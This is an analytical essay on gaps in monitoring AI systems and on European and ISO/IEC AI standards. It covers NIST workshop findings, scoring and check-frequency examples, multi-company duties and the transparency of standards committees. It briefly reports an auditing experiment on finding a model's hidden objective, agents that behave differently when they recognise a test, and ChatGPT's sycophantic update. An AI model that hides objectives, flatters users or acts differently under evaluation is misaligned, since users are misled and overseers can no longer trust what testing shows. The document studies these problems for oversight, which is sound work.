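Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers on monitoring and drafted categories from them, partly with help from three language models. NIST then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two were by invitation, one with 33 federal staff and the other with 26 outside experts. The third, with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, but the total given in the document is over 250. The collection of papers grew to 87 as the team followed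 citations and took suggestions from participants. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

Participants wanted trusted guidance on which tools to use and on what to do when a monitor finds something odd. They lacked baselines for comparing results and thresholds for taking action. Correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Logs are scattered across many servers, which makes it hard to reconstruct what a system did. Companies also share little information. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the customers say so, and privacy law can stop customers from sharing their logs.

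A study of this kind can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. People who accept an invitation to discuss monitoring probably work for organisations that already do some. Following citations also tends to find papers from the same circle of researchers. NIST didn't record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. If ten participants mention logging and two mention ground truth, logging isn't necessarily the bigger problem. The search for papers ended in June 2025, before ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2 and ETSI published its method for continuous auditing, so some of the guidance the study found missing now exists.

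### What the gaps lead to

Common thresholds are still missing, which makes products hard to compare. ISO's quality standards let an organisation combine its measurements into one score. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, gives a possible formula:

score = sum of weight × (measurement ÷ benchmark)

The benchmark can be a product's best past measurement. Suppose one supplier's chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, against a record of 95%, and another's answers 72%, which equals its record. If each supplier uses its own record as the benchmark and correctness is the only measure, the first scores 0.95 (90/95) and the second 1.00 (72/72). A bank that chose the higher score would buy the worse chatbot. Trenta concludes that an organisation can always rate a product against its own targets, but that comparing different products is much harder.

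There is also no general rule for how often to measure. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Suppose the bank can afford to grade about 1,200 chatbot replies a month, and the share of bad replies jumps from 10% to 15%. Each check uses replies from that day and has a false alarm rate of up to 5%:

| Schedule | Replies per check | Chance that one check detects the jump | Average delay | False alarms a year without a fault |
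|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 40 | 24% | 4 days | 15 |
| Weekly | 280 | 82% | 5 days | 2 or 3 |
| Monthly | 1,200 | Over 99% | 15 days | Fewer than 1 |

Daily checks detect this fault only about a day sooner than weekly ones and raise six times as many false alarms. But if the share of bad replies jumped to 40%, daily checks would almost always detect it within a day, while weekly checks would take three and a half days on average. Standards that set a maximum delay in detecting a fault of a given size would therefore make more sense than standards that prescribe an interval between checks. At present, a supplier can call any of these schedules continuous.

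Duties become unclear when several companies are involved. Suppose a software company builds the bank's chatbot on another developer's model. The developer updates the model, and the chatbot starts quoting the wrong fees in Polish. The developer knows about the update but not the fees. The software company sees the replies but doesn't know they are wrong. The bank gets the complaints but can't see which version of the model is running. The fault may last for weeks even if all three are monitoring diligently.

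The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between provider and deployer. But the Commission's request for standards leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Contracts therefore have to settle who announces updates, who measures their effects and who can switch back to the old version.

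Outsiders have little access, and participants said third-party evaluations are often "one-off events". Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An auditor who can only send invented applications to the lender's model is in a similar position to that team.

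Agents that act over many steps are the hardest for the standards to cover. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to move a customer's account from another bank, and gets each step right 99% of the time. A monitor that grades single steps would report 99% accuracy, but the agent would complete only 61% of the transfers without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰) if its errors are independent and it never corrects them.

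Some failures come from steps that are each allowed but cause harm in combination. A bank's agent may be allowed to change a customer's phone number on request and to send a password reset to the number on file. If it does both for a stranger, the stranger controls the account. To detect this, the bank has to log and judge whole sequences of actions, which participants said was costly for long tasks. Agents also lack a standard form of identification, so another bank may not know whose agent it is dealing with. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

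### Whose risks count?

The JRC's main criticism of the international standards is that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag possible fraud. It suspends each flagged claim and spends €30 checking it. Each fraud it stops saves €3,000. The office could wrongly suspend 90 honest claimants for every fraudster it catches and still save money, because the 91 checks would cost €2,730. Some of those 90 people may be unable to pay their rent. The office could treat harm to claimants as a risk to its own objectives, but it would then decide how much that harm counts.

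Standards for product quality can miss the problem too. A recruitment tool might accurately predict which applicants will take parental leave. It would score well on functional correctness, even though an employer that used its predictions to reject those applicants would be discriminating.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement because of "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk. TR 29119-11 and TR 24027 are also ruled out because they contain only guidance.

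The ISO documents can still be useful for legal purposes. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, an earlier JRC study by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, found that the international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements, and that European standards bodies planned to address many of the remaining gaps. The mismatch is more about which harms count than how to measure them. The benefits office could use the false positive rate from TR 24027 to measure harm to honest claimants, but its reason to care about the result would have to come from elsewhere.

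### Should committees settle questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that the EU is using standards to implement fundamental rights requirements for the first time. Davis and Schmidt question the committees' legitimacy but point out that the alternative, seeking agreement among groups with opposing interests, may be impossible on bias. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that either the Act or its standards would answer the hard legal and political questions.

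The Commission replies that there are safeguards. Seven of its officials follow the work of JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the standards. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. An interim review in February 2025 did find problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

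These safeguards work best when the law gives reviewers something to compare a draft with. Suppose a draft standard on bias allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. Reviewers could check whether the prescribed sample was large enough to measure that gap, but they couldn't check the 5-point limit against the Act, which gives no figure. A committee of engineers is well placed to judge the sample size, but the acceptable gap is a political choice that legislators or regulators should make openly. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

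### Do standards need numbers?

Defenders of standards without thresholds argue that the right threshold depends on the use. The JRC accepts that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants standards to require providers to show that their own choices are appropriate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly expects risk management to help a provider work out what the Act's vaguer words, such as "appropriate", mean for its product.

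Epic's sepsis model partly supports this argument, because each health system needed a different alert threshold to catch 60% of cases. But the 60% target was the same at every site, so a standard could set the share of cases to catch and let each hospital find the threshold that achieves it.

Another defence is that standards for processes age more slowly than standards for particular measures. Manheim and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, warn that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. TR 29119-11 fits this defence, since its neuron coverage measures have performed poorly in experiments, while metamorphic testing, a general procedure, was still in ISTQB's 2026 syllabus.

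ChatGPT's sycophantic update is a harder case. A numerical limit would have helped only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy. A rule requiring OpenAI to resolve its expert testers' concerns before release could have stopped the update even if nobody had predicted the fault. However, OpenAI's process already included those testers, and the company released the update anyway. A process standard needs to specify who can block a release, because otherwise a company can follow every step and ignore what it learns.

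Standards for particular sectors or technologies could also add the missing numbers. Trenta found one example, a 2020 benchmark for AI processors from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It includes a target of 74.9% accuracy for a specific neural network on a specific set of images. A fixed target works here because every processor is tested on the same network and images. A lender's applicants differ from its competitors' and change every year, so a fixed accuracy target would partly measure who applied. A limit on the gap between predicted and actual defaults would work better across lenders and years.

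So far, even the narrower standards tend to describe methods. ISO/IEC 23282, a draft standard on language systems, covers how to choose, apply and interpret metrics, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The newsletter's description of the draft mentions no minimum scores.

### Slow drafting and closed meetings

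The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, and EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard nearly three and a half years later. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in September 2025 that an early draft of EN 18286 had drawn more than 1,100 comments, and the risk management draft more than 1,300. EN 18286 then failed its public enquiry in January 2026, with another 1,288 comments. The project's editor had to propose a response to each, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in March to discuss the disputed ones.

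Adopting an ISO/IEC document is quicker than writing a new standard, but those documents were written for other aims. Most of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). While standards are delayed, companies turn to faster, unofficial frameworks. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns that this leads to inconsistency and lets firms choose the rules that suit them.

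The published documents can also be hard to get. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. People should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission now that the Official Journal has cited it. The ruling doesn't help with TR 24027 or TR 29119-11, which have no such legal effect. A rejected applicant who wants to check how the lender used a metric from TR 24027 has to buy the document or rely on a preview or someone else's summary.

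It is hard to establish who writes the standards, because drafts and minutes are confidential and JTC 21's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the 143 committee members it identified came from companies and 24 from consultancies, 55% in all. In its questions to the European Commission (2025), it put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%. The Commission, however, cites the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

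Neither count is complete. Of the survey's 195 eligible participants, 146 responded. If everyone who didn't respond worked for industry, the other groups' share could be as low as 38%. Corporate Europe Observatory might also count some of the "independents" as consultants.

Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, since drafting takes years and large companies can more easily pay staff to do it. The EU gives groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment several million euros a year for standards work of all kinds, but the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still limit their participation. The Commission also argues, reasonably, that industry should take part because the work needs people who build these systems, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them.

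That is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their names secret. The Commission argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. This is plausible for draft text, which the standards bodies later sell, but much less so for a list of participants and their employers. The court left open whether the public may see such lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In a decision of 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).
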